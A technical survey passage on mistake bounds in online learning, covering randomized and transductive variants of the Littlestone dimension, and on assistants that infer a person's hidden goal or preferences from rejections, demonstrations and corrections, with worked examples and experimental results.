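Cut-offs on a continuous scale, in the last row of the table, have no mistake bound, even though they are easy to learn from random examples.

A worker who learns from random apples can use the smallest apple that the foreman has called large as the cut-off. This rule is wrong only about apples between the true cut-off and that apple. Consider the range of sizes just above the true cut-off that contains 5% of all apples. If at least one example falls in this range, the worker's error rate is at most 5%. The chance that 90 random examples all miss it is 0.95⁹⁰, which is just under 1%. So 90 apples are enough, wherever the cut-off is and however sizes are distributed. (If fewer than 5% of apples are large, the error rate is below 5% anyway.)

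Sutherland and Hu show that an adversary who keeps halving the range of sizes still in doubt always leaves both answers possible, so the class shatters trees of every depth. After 20 rounds, this range covers about a millionth of the scale. If sizes were spread evenly, a random apple would fall in it about once in a million times, but the adversary chooses an apple from it every time.

With random apples, the worker keeps making mistakes, but less and less often. The answer in round t is wrong only if the new apple is the smallest large apple so far. Each of the first t apples is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of this is at most 1/t. The expected number of mistakes over the first thousand apples is therefore at most about 7.5.

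### Learners that toss coins

Littlestone's theorem covers only deterministic learners, whose answers an adversary can work out in advance. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) found the smallest expected number of mistakes that a randomized learner can guarantee. In their version of the game, the learner announces a probability p of answering "yes", and the adversary sees p but not the coin toss.

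Against such a learner, the adversary can toss a fair coin to choose the right answer at each point of a mistake tree. The learner then has a 50% chance of a mistake in each round, whatever p is. The expected number of mistakes is therefore half the average length of the path that the coin tosses pick. The *randomized Littlestone dimension*, RL, is the largest such expected number over all trees that the class shatters, including trees whose paths differ in length.

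A learner can match this number. For a given case, let RL(yes) and RL(no) be the randomized dimensions of the two groups of surviving candidates. The learner answers "yes" with probability

p = (1 + RL(yes) − RL(no)) / 2,

or with probability 0 or 1 if the formula falls outside that range. When p lies strictly between 0 and 1, this makes the mistake expected now plus the mistakes still to come equal for both possible right answers. The common value is half of 1 + RL(yes) + RL(no), which is also what the adversary can force by presenting this case, so it never exceeds RL of the version space.

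When the host offers bread first, the four bread-eaters have RL = 1 and the five soup-eaters have RL = 15/16. The host should therefore predict "yes" with probability 17/32. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 17/32 + 15/16 if the guest refuses and at most 15/32 + 1 if the guest eats the bread. Both sums equal 47/32, or about 1.47, compared with two mistakes for the best deterministic host.

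Randomness can at most halve the number of mistakes, because a complete tree of depth d has an average path length of d. For the eight cut-offs, it reduces three mistakes to 1.5. Podnieks's method, which takes the majority vote of three randomly drawn candidates, guarantees about 1.502, so it was already almost optimal for this class. But with a million candidates that each give "yes" on one case, RL is only negligibly below 1, so randomness hardly helps.

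Filmus and colleagues show that the adversary does not need a very long game to force these mistakes. If RL is M, the adversary can force at least M − √(8M ln M) − 1 expected mistakes in any game of more than 2M rounds. For M = 1,000, that is more than 760 expected mistakes in 2,001 rounds. They also extend the dimension to problems where no candidate is always right, and use it to bound regret.

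### Learners that see the cases in advance

In *transductive* online learning, the adversary must announce all the cases in advance. This can let a learner guarantee few mistakes on a problem where it otherwise couldn't guarantee any limit. If n apples are known in advance, cut-offs that agree on every apple are interchangeable, which leaves at most n + 1 candidates. The halving algorithm then makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes even on a continuous scale, or 9 for a thousand apples.

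Hanneke, Moran and Shafer found in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) that the two dimensions of a class determine how the number of mistakes grows with n. The number stays constant if the Littlestone dimension is finite, grows in proportion to log n if only the VC dimension is finite, as it is for these cut-offs, and equals n if both are infinite.

When the Littlestone dimension d is finite, the constant is at most d, but for thirty years nobody knew how far below d it could be. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour, who introduced the setting in 1995, had by 1997 a lower bound of order √(log d) for every class, and a class for which two-thirds of d mistakes are enough. Hanneke and colleagues raised the lower bound to order log d. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, then settled the rate at √d with two results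 for deterministic players:

- For every class with d ≥ 800, the adversary can force at least √d/10 mistakes.
- For every d ≥ 43, there is a class with Littlestone dimension d on which some learner makes at most a constant times √d mistakes.

A reduction to the square root is therefore the largest possible, and for many classes there is no reduction at all. If every labelling of d cases is possible, the adversary can still force d mistakes. With the eight cut-offs, the foreman can still force three mistakes by announcing the sizes 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. This list contains the whole mistake tree, and the answers for apples off the foreman's path follow from earlier answers, so the worker learns nothing new from them.

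Any gain for the learner comes from seeing the list in advance. Chase and colleagues note that an adversary who fixes the list but reveals it one case at a time can still force d mistakes on a deterministic learner, by simulating the learner beforehand.

The lower bound comes from an adversary who forces mistakes selectively. Contradicting the learner at every opportunity might leave only one candidate, and the adversary could then force no more mistakes. Chase and colleagues' adversary therefore contradicts the learner only if at least a fraction 2^(−√d/2) of the version space supports each answer, and otherwise declares the majority answer right. The proof needs only about 2ᵈ candidates, and each forced mistake divides their number by at most 2^(√d/2). The list is short enough that the other rounds together remove only about half of the candidates. By the end the answers identify a single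 candidate, and getting from 2ᵈ down to one takes on the order of √d forced mistakes.

For d = 1,000,000, this lets the adversary force at least 100 mistakes, but the list of cases may have to be enormous. If the adversary can force M mistakes on some list, it can do so on one with 2ᴹ − 1 cases, and some classes need that many. For a list of n cases, the guarantee is the smaller of √d/10 and log₂(n + 1), rounded down, so with a thousand cases it is only 9.

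The upper bound uses a class that Chase and colleagues built for the purpose. They illustrate the idea with the number 53, which is 110101 in binary. An adversary who may choose any six digits can make a learner guess all of them wrong. The number can also be written as 64 digits that are all 0 except for a single 1, whose position gives the number. A learner who always guesses 0 then makes only one mistake and ends up with the same information.

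Their class hides a code of the second kind in a mistake tree with 2ᵈ − 1 cases. Each candidate has its own path through the tree and gives the answers that path requires. Off the path, it answers 0 except for rare 1s at random places. In the standard game, the adversary can force d mistakes by presenting only cases on the target's path. But a list announced in advance has to cover many possible paths, so most of its cases lie off the target's path. The learner can safely guess 0 on those cases, and the answers gradually identify the target. Once few enough candidates remain, the learner switches to halving.

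Early in the list, before the learner has this information, it predicts so that each mistake on the path rules out at least a third of the early cases that might still be on the path. This keeps the early mistakes to order √d as well. The learner often cannot tell whether a case is on the path, so it runs a copy of the strategy for each possibility and combines the copies' predictions in a weighted vote.

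The rate depends on how rare the 1s are. If each has probability 2^(−k), the adversary can force about d/k mistakes by using 1s off the path, or about k/2 mistakes on the path before the 0s have revealed much. Setting k near √d balances the two.

Chase and colleagues leave open whether an efficient learner can achieve this rate and whether the rate requires a class with so many cases. Their tree has almost 8.8 trillion cases even at d = 43.

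## Helping a person whose goal is hidden

Helping is most like prediction when the person can reject bad help. For that case, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that an assistant can help while having at most log₂|G| offers rejected, where G is the set of goals the person might have. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) restated the proof in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, connected it to Littlestone's work and tested assistants with people.

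### The hidden-goal model

Both papers build on the Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. In a *hidden-goal* Markov decision process, a person and an assistant take turns. The person starts with a goal g, drawn from a finite set G with probability p(g), and keeps it throughout. The assistant observes every state and everything the person does, but never the goal. It also knows how likely the person is to take each action in each state, for each possible goal. Its task is to maximise the total reward, which may depend on the goal.

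For example, a cook might be making one of eight dishes while the assistant fetches ingredients. The assistant doesn't know which dish it is, but the cook's own choices of ingredient narrow it down.

Fern and Tadepalli give three reasons why this general problem can be very hard. The person may act so badly alone that their actions reveal little about the goal. The person may also ignore help that would have benefited them, and the assistant may leave them worse off than having no assistant.

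### Help that the person can refuse

The *helper-action* model rules out all three difficulties. For every action that the person can take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening a door before the person walks through it. Each round has four steps:

1. The assistant sees the current state and offers an action.
2. If the action is acceptable for the person's goal, the person takes it and the assistant earns a reward of 1.
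3. If not, the person takes some other action that is acceptable, and the assistant earns nothing.
4. The assistant sees what the person did and which state comes next.

An action is acceptable if it is about as good as anything the person could do without help. Several actions may be acceptable, because two routes can be equally short. An assistant that knew the goal would earn 1 in every round, so the regret of an assistant that doesn't know it is the number of its offers the person rejects.

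Fern and colleagues describe the helper action as "a prediction of the user action", so the helper earns the most reward by making the fewest mistakes. They note that, unlike in Littlestone's setting, the predictions need not be yes-or-no answers and the cases come from a Markov process instead of an arbitrary sequence. Using a Markov process does not weaken the guarantee, since a mistake bound holds for any sequence.

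Another difference is that more than one answer can be right. If two doors both lead towards the goal, the person goes through whichever one the assistant opens, so the assistant's choice affects which room comes next. A mistake bound allows for this, because it holds even if an adversary chooses each case based on the learner's earlier answers. But the halving proof needs a small change.

### Why each rejection halves the weight

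The assistant uses a form of prior-weighted halving, with goals as the candidates. For each action, it sums the prior probabilities of the goals in the version space for which that action is acceptable, then offers the action with the highest total. Fern and Tadepalli call this policy *myopic* because the assistant considers only whether the person will accept the next offer and ignores what it might learn from that offer.

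In ordinary halving, each candidate votes for one answer. Here, a goal can vote for several actions, so the votes may add up to more than the total weight. The proof avoids this problem by using both parts of the person's response, the refusal and the action they take instead:

1. Let W be the total weight of the version space before the offer, and let w(a) be the weight of the goals in it for which action *a* is acceptable.
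2. Suppose the assistant offers *a*, and the person rejects it and does *b*.
3. The refusal rules out every goal for which *a* is acceptable, because a person with such a goal would have taken the offer. At most W − w(a) remains.
4. The action *b* rules out every goal for which *b* is not acceptable. At most w(b) remains, and this is no more than w(a), because the assistant offered the action with the highest total.
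5. The remaining weight is therefore no more than the smaller of W − w(a) and w(a). These two numbers add up to W, so the smaller is at most W/2.

Suppose there are ten equally likely goals. Five require going up, four require going right, and one allows either. The assistant offers "up", which is acceptable for six of the goals. If the person goes right instead, only the four goals that require going right remain.

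The person's true goal g always stays in the version space, so after n rejections p(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ. This gives four bounds:

- For a particular goal g, the person rejects at most log₂(1/p(g)) offers.
- On average over goals, the person rejects at most Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g)) offers. This sum is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, written H(p).
- If the assistant gives every goal the same weight, the person rejects at most log₂|G| offers whatever the goal is, even if the goals are not equally likely.
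- If the assistant uses a wrong prior q, the person rejects at most log₂(1/q(g)) offers for goal g. The average is then at most H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(g) log₂(p(g)/q(g)) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero if q equals p and grows as q becomes less accurate.

Fern and Tadepalli find the entropy bound satisfying because entropy also measures how much information the person would have to send the assistant to specify the goal.

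The myopic policy does not use all the available evidence. If one goal makes the observed action certain and another gives it a one-in-ten chance, a Bayesian would shift weight towards the first goal, but the policy leaves their relative weights unchanged. In return, the assistant needs to know only which actions are acceptable for each goal, not how often the person chooses each one.

### Four folders

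Suppose a person saves a file in one of four folders. The first screen offers Invoices and Other. Other leads to Letters and Personal, and Personal leads to Photos and Recipes. On each screen, the assistant suggests which option to open.

The folders' probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the two options on every screen have equal weight and the myopic policy may break the tie either way. The table compares an assistant that always suggests the first option with one that suggests Other, then Personal, then Photos.

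| Folder | Probability | Bound on rejections | Suggesting Invoices, Letters, Photos | Suggesting Other, Personal, Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Letters | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Photos | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipes | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The average bound of 1.75 is the entropy. Both assistants make half that many mistakes on average, because each suggestion has an even chance of being right. If the assistant knew nothing about the person's habits and gave the folders equal weight, the bound would be 2 for every folder, which is 0.25 more than the entropy. Even if it had the four probabilities in reverse order, the average bound would rise only to 2.625.

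### The best possible assistant

In general, no assistant can do much better than the logarithmic bound. Fern and Tadepalli prove this with a balanced binary tree of choices that has one equally likely goal at the end of each path. Each path has log₂|G| choices, and every offer has a 50% chance of rejection whatever the assistant does, so the person rejects log₂(|G|)/2 offers on average. With 1,024 goals, this is five rejections, while the upper bound is ten. The paper leaves open whether this gap can be closed.

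The best worst-case bound for a particular problem may be much lower. Suppose that each goal has only one acceptable action in each state and that every action has a deterministic outcome. The routes to all the goals then form a tree, and every point in it has a *rank*. The end of a route has rank 0. Any other point has the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two or more branches share that rank. Fern and Tadepalli prove that the rank at the top of the tree is the smallest bound on rejections that an assistant can guarantee.

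The assistant achieves this number by offering the branch with the highest rank. If the person rejects it, they move to a branch whose rank is at least 1 lower than the rank of the point they left. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm works the same way, except that an adversary chooses its cases, whereas here the tree fixes them in advance.

In the folder example, the last screen has two branches of rank 0, so its rank is 1. Each earlier screen has one branch of rank 1 and one of rank 0, so its rank is also 1. An assistant that suggests Other and then Personal therefore never has more than one rejection. Reducing the worst case doesn't increase the average number of rejections here, because both assistants in the table follow the myopic policy, which minimises that average when each goal has only one acceptable action per state.

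The 2010 paper also works through a *doorman* problem, in which a person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something and the assistant opens doors ahead of them. When the person starts in the bottom left corner, the best policy guarantees at most one rejection. An assistant that opens the door on the right first may get two rejections if the person wants the gold in the second column or the kitchen in the first column. The rank formula doesn't cover this grid directly because two moves can be equally good.

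Finding the best policy can take far more computation than following the myopic one. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The class PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest problems in each class are called *complete*, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.

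| Model | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, certain outcomes | Can an assistant reach a given average reward? | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, random outcomes | Can an assistant reach a given average reward? | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, certain outcomes, at most k acceptable actions | What is the lowest worst-case regret? | NP-complete |
| Helper actions, certain outcomes, one acceptable action | What is the lowest worst-case regret? | Solvable in polynomial time |

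The proof for the hidden-goal model turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, and the person chooses by tossing a coin. The goal is one clause of a long formula, and the assistant earns a reward at the end if that clause is true. Because the assistant learns nothing about the goal until then, it can be certain of the reward only if it can make every clause true however the coins land. Deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete.

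In the helper-action version, chance events in the environment replace the person's coin tosses, and the person accepts every offer except possibly the last. Any assistant is therefore rejected at most once, and the hard question is whether it can avoid that rejection. So these results do not conflict with the logarithmic bound, which guarantees few mistakes but not the fewest possible.

The mistake bound also helps prove the NP result. A computer can check a policy quickly only if the policy's full description is short enough. For a given goal, each rejection splits the description into at most k continuations, and there are at most log₂|G| rejections. The goal therefore appears on at most k^(log₂|G|) branches, which equals |G| when k is 2.

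### Trials with people and recorded requests

Fern and colleagues tested three assistants that used a more flexible variant of the myopic policy. Each assistant kept a Bayesian probability for every goal and began by assuming that the person acts almost optimally. It then chose the action with the lowest expected cost, as if it would learn the goal immediately afterwards.

Twelve computer science graduate students took part in the first two trials. In the doorman trial, they started at the centre of a 7 × 7 grid and fetched an item the experimenters had named. In the kitchen trial, they prepared one of eight recipes with ingredients from two shelves, and the assistant could do anything except pour ingredients or put them back. The third trial used 810 recorded requests to open or save files among 226 folders, and a simulated user accepted any suggestion that shortened the route.

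| Trial | Comparison | With the assistant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | 750 actions | 339 actions | 55% |
| Kitchen | 3,188 actions | 1,175 actions | 64% |
| Folders | 1.37 clicks per file | 1.23 clicks per file | 10% |

For the two trials with students, the comparison is with the smallest number of actions a person would need without help, and the table shows the better of two versions of the assistant. For the folders, the comparison is with an existing prediction program, which needed far fewer clicks than the 2.6 that Windows required. In the doorman trial, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. It could not have saved the other 22% because the person always had to open the first door.

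Planning further ahead brought only modest gains. With simulated users in the doorman grid, planning three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, planning further ahead made almost no difference.

Fern and colleagues classify the doorman and folder problems as helper-action problems, because the person can ignore a wrong door or folder without extra physical effort. The kitchen problem is not one, because the assistant can take several actions in a row and the cook cannot ignore them. The largest saving still came in the kitchen, so an assistant can be useful where the theorem doesn't apply.

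The students did not entirely fit the theorem's assumptions even in the doorman grid. Some took poor routes, and others kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did. The halving proof requires the assistant to have an accurate model of which actions each person finds acceptable for each goal. If the model lists both "up" and "right" as acceptable for fetching the gold, but the person always goes right, then the person's refusal to go up would eliminate the gold as a goal. The assistants in the trials could recover from such errors because they lowered a goal's probability instead of removing the goal. The doorman assistant also revised its estimate of the person's habits after each task, and it still saved about half of the actions when people took poor routes.

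### When bad help has a cost

In the helper-action model, a rejected offer carries no penalty for the person. Fern and Tadepalli include Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip", an animated office assistant, among the systems that fit this description. But its interruptions annoyed many users, a penalty the model leaves out.

If a rejection has no consequences beyond a small cost, that cost only multiplies the bound, as in ordinary halving. However, making an offer in every round may no longer be sensible. Suppose ten goals are equally likely and each requires a different action. Any offer has a 10% chance of success. If success earns 1 and rejection costs 1, the expected result of making an offer is −0.8, so it may be better to wait and watch what the person does. (Harm that nobody can undo is a more serious problem, because later good behaviour cannot make up for it.)

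*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that is penalised for mistakes. It helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft from a plan that it cannot see. The assistant can place and break blocks, earning 1 for each correct change and losing 1 for each wrong one, so a change is worth making only if it is more likely right than wrong. With proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training method, most of the assistant's changes were wrong early in training, and it learned to build almost nothing.

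AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing the action. One part of a neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. In simulations, a model of a human player needed about 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about four actions.

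Real players also tested the assistants by building the same house several times with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

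The worst-case bound would be useless in this game. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so log₂|G| is at least 1,328, which exceeds the 1,100 positions in the building area. AssistanceZero instead relies on similarities between houses, which it learns from examples. This corresponds to using an informative prior, although Laidlaw and colleagues do not prove a mistake bound.

Helping one person may also harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of a bystander whose actions lead to many outcomes without an assistant, but to only one once an assistant is helping someone else. This loss would not appear in the helper-action model, which includes only the offers that the person being helped accepts or rejects.

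### When the person responds to the assistant

Fern and Tadepalli assume that the person is "agnostic about the assistant", which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. The set of acceptable actions for each goal has to stay the same whatever the assistant does. If a person turned down a good offer to make a point, for example, the assistant could discard the true goal.

People who know about the assistant may choose actions that show it what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how an assistant can fail by overlooking this. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that already has one block on top of another. The target is either an L or a second shape. The next block can go on top or at the side for the L, but only at the side for the second shape.

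Suppose the robot starts with belief b in the second shape and assumes that the person builds as if alone. A person who wants an L would put the next block at the side half of the time, so seeing a block there raises the robot's belief in the second shape only to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 1/4, the new belief is 2/5, so the robot still considers the L more likely and completes it by adding a block on top. If the person puts a block on top, the robot completes the L by adding one at the side. A person who wants the second shape therefore cannot get it whenever b is below 1/3.

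The robot can avoid this by assuming that the person anticipates the misunderstanding. Someone who wants an L would then put the block on top, because a block at the side might mislead the robot. So a block at the side must mean the second shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of problems, one such round of reasoning about each other is enough to reveal the goal after a single action.

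This failure also depends on the robot being able to act without permission. In the helper-action model, the robot would offer to put a block on top, the person would refuse, and the robot would have made one mistake.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the person and the assistant both learn, and the person's preference can change from round to round. Suppose a customer wants tea, coffee or juice and can show the waiter either a red or a blue card. They have not agreed on what the cards mean, so they must develop a code as they go. A code specifies which card the customer shows for each drink and which drink the waiter brings for each card. *Assistance regret* is the difference between the reward of the best fixed code in hindsight and the reward they earn.

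The paper gives a learning algorithm for each side. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best code's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand how the person will announce a change of plan, the shortfall grows only roughly as √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized solution, which most computer scientists doubt. This is because choosing the best response to each of k signals can be as hard as choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible.

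The guarantee covers only a customer who follows their half of the method, which includes changing plans only rarely. The preferences must also be settled before the first round. If an adversary can choose each drink after watching the previous rounds, it can always find one that the pair has at most an even chance of getting right, so they succeed at most half of the time on average. The least requested drink makes up at most a third of the orders, so the best code in hindsight succeeds at least two-thirds of the time. The regret is therefore at least a sixth of the number of rounds. Littlestone's adversary can also react to the learner, but a single target has to fit all of its answers, whereas here the preference can change every round.

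In another approach, the helper learns from how the person adapts to it. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies a helper that sees only what the person does and never how well things are going, such as an exoskeleton that supports someone's walking but cannot measure their effort. Isa (2026) describes the method in a poster on the same work. The helper announces a rule that links its own setting to the person's action. The person adapts to this rule for a while, and the helper then starts a new rule from the point they have reached.

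Suppose the walker's effort is (x − 3)² + (u − 2)², where x describes the walker's stride and u is the exoskeleton's setting. They start at x = 3 and u = 0, where the effort is 4. The exoskeleton first follows the rule u = x − 3. The walker settles at x = 4, now the easiest stride, which makes u = 1 and reduces the effort to 2. The exoskeleton then switches to u = 5 − x, and the walker settles at x = 3 and u = 2, where the effort is 0. Each new rule still allows the previous combination of x and u, so a walker who finds the easiest stride under each rule never ends up worse off.

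Isa and colleagues prove that the excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor with every rule. They assume that the cost changes smoothly, that it becomes steeper the further it is above its minimum, and that the available rules point in useful directions. If the excess starts at 4 and at least halves each time, the excess at the start and after each rule adds up to at most 8, however many rules follow. This total resembles a mistake bound, but it leaves out the effort of adapting to each rule. If the person's adjustments are noisy, some excess may remain permanently, and then the total has no limit. The method converged consistently in experiments with 80 people, and in others where a learning program replaced the person.

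This helper has no list of possible goals and never works out what the person is trying to minimise. It depends on the person responding to each new rule, so it would learn nothing from someone who walked the same way whatever the exoskeleton did.

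## Learning a person's preferences from corrections

The helper-action model assumes a finite list of goals, but many preferences are matters of degree, such as how much someone would pay for a quieter hotel room. The candidates are then points in a continuous region. An assistant can't count these points, so it can instead measure the volume they fill and try to shrink it with every mistake.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

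Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) poses this as a series of rounds in which the assistant can make mistakes. The person's reward combines a task reward R, which changes from task to task, with a personal reward θ*, which stays the same. The assistant knows only R. For a self-driving car, R might reward completing a parallel park, while θ* covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

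Each round has four steps:

1. A task arrives, with its options and its task reward R.
2. The assistant proposes a course of action.
3. The person compares it with the best one available under θ* + R. If the loss is no more than a tolerance ε, the person accepts it and reveals nothing else.
4. If the loss is greater than ε, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best course of action.

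Each option has a vector x of d features, and its value is (θ* + R)·x, the sum of its features weighted by θ* + R. Each weight in θ* lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of an option's features sum to at most 1. In a Markov decision process, a policy's features can be the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. The bound then depends on the number of states rather than the much larger number of possible policies.

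Suppose an assistant books hotels for someone who gives quiet a weight of 0.5 and a central location a weight of 0.1, and ε is 0.1. Hotel A scores 0.8 for quiet and 0.1 for location, and hotel B scores 0.2 and 0.7. A is worth 0.41 to the person and B 0.17. The assistant knows nothing about the weights yet and books B. The loss is 0.24, which exceeds ε, so the person points to A.

Each hidden weight is a cut-off on a continuous scale, so there would be no mistake bound if every error counted, however small. The tolerance makes a bound possible because an adversary can force only finitely many mistakes large enough to count.

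### Halving by volume

Amin and colleagues' assistant keeps an ellipsoid (an ellipse in two dimensions) that contains the person's true weights, θ*, and acts as if θ* were at its centre. In the hotel example, it starts with a disc centred on (0, 0). The person's correction shows that quiet has a larger weight than location, which rules out half of the disc. The smallest ellipse around the other half is centred on (1/3, −1/3), which is the assistant's next guess.

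On the next trip, the person has meetings in the centre, so the task reward adds 0.5 to the weight on location. B is now worth 0.52 and A is worth 0.46. The assistant books A because its guess for the weight on location is still too low, but the loss is 0.06 and the person accepts.

The proof follows the volume of the ellipsoid:

1. Let c be the centre, x the assistant's choice and x* the person's. If the choice was a mistake, then (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε.
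2. The assistant chose the best option for c, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0.
3. Subtracting gives (θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The assistant therefore keeps only the candidates θ for which (θ − c)·(x* − x) ≥ 0, and θ* is one of them.
4. The boundary of this set passes through c, so it cuts the ellipsoid in half. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume.
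5. For any θ that the cut eliminates, (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) > ε. Since the features of x* and x differ by at most 2 in total, θ must differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in some weight. The candidates closer to θ* than this always survive, and they fill at least a ball of radius ε/4.
6. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, the smallest that contains every allowed set of weights. Its volume is (4√d/ε)ᵈ times that of the small ball.

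After M mistakes, M/(2(d + 1)) is therefore at most d ln(4√d/ε), which gives

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

This is of order d² log(d/ε). For two weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the assistant makes at most 48 mistakes. The limit would be 11 if each mistake halved the volume, but the new ellipsoid includes some candidates that the cut had eliminated. In two dimensions, each mistake is guaranteed to shrink the volume to at most about 0.85 of its previous value, and in 100 dimensions to at most about 0.995. In return, the assistant needs to store only a centre and a d × d matrix, however many corrections it has received.

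Amin and colleagues also prove that any assistant can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Their adversary applies the apple foreman's strategy to each of d randomly drawn weights in turn, setting the task reward so that both answers are equally likely. Each pass through the weights forces about d/2 mistakes and halves the range of every weight, so the adversary can make about log(1/ε) passes.

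An assistant that chooses the tasks needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to find every weight to within ε, whatever the number of states. It designs a task in which the person can either stay in the starting state or move to a reference state with zero reward. The person's policy covers every starting state, so one demonstration shows whether each weight is above or below the level set by the task reward. The assistant can then run a binary search on every weight at once, and seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. But this requires complete control over the tasks, and a car, for example, can't change the street layout to learn its owner's preferences about pedestrians.

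Demonstrating a whole policy is also demanding, so Amin and colleagues consider a person who demonstrates a single run. The run starts from the state in which the assistant went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state. A single run's outcome depends partly on chance, so the assistant combines a batch of corrections before each cut. The bound then rises to the order of (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)) and holds with probability 1 − δ.

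### When the person only improves the suggestion

People often can't demonstrate the best option because they don't know it or finding it would take too much effort. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), the person only has to return something better than the algorithm's suggestion. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and someone clicks on B and D, they would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, although an even better list may exist.

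The quality of a correction is measured by a number α between 0 and 1. A correction is α-informative if it closes at least a share α of the gap in value between the suggestion and the best option. If the suggested film is worth 4 to the person and the best is worth 10, an α of 0.5 means the person picks one worth at least 7. The learner doesn't need α as an input.

The *preference perceptron* algorithm keeps a list of weights w that starts at zero. It suggests the best option according to w, then adds the features of the person's correction to w and subtracts those of its own suggestion. The proof compares the length of w with w·w*, where w* is the person's true weights. If no option's features have a length above 1, the length of w is at most 2√T after T rounds, because the suggestion was always at least as good as the correction according to the old w. The product w·w* equals the total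 improvement from all the corrections. If w* has length 1, this total can't exceed the length of w, so the total regret is at most 2√T/α.

With α = 0.5, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 400, or 0.04 per round. With more rounds, the bound on the average regret falls towards zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that the √T rate is unavoidable in general. In their proof, an adversary introduces a new feature in every round, so earlier corrections never help.

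To test whether clicks provide this kind of feedback, they used records of 16 students who had each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, then used relevance judgements from five assessors to check whether the new order was better. The new order was better for about 60% of the searches and worse for about 10%. The clicks remained informative when the experimenters had reversed the order of the top ten results or swapped the first two.

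They also ran the algorithm with simulated users on two public datasets. In web ranking, corrections with α = 0.1 produced much less than ten times the regret of corrections with α = 1. When the corrections came from real relevance ratings, which no set of weights fits exactly, the regret levelled off above zero. The perceptron still did better for most of the run than a ranking support vector machine, a standard method. It also took 30 minutes instead of 20 hours. It had lower regret, too, when it recommended films to about 3,000 simulated users based on real ratings.

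Coactive learning assumes that the learner knows every feature the person cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) relaxes this assumption by letting the person criticise an example, which can reveal a missing feature. For instance, a hotel guest might complain about the breakfast when the assistant had considered only quiet and location.

### A finite total loss

If the number of features is fixed, the total regret can stay bounded. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what a senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor gives each of d attributes, such as side effects and recovery time, a fixed weight that the junior doctor is never told. In this problem, called *online inverse linear optimisation*, the regret is the total shortfall of the recommendations,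 measured by the senior doctor's weights. Unlike repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the problem has no tolerance, so even a tiny shortfall adds to the total.

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider gave the first algorithm for this problem in 2017, with regret of order √T. In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the regret to order d log T by acting on the centre of gravity of the surviving region. They also found a bound that doesn't depend on T but is exponential in d. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) points out that tracking such a region takes more and more computation, because every round adds a constraint. It aims for logarithmic regret with computation per round that doesn't grow with T, which an online Newton method achieves.

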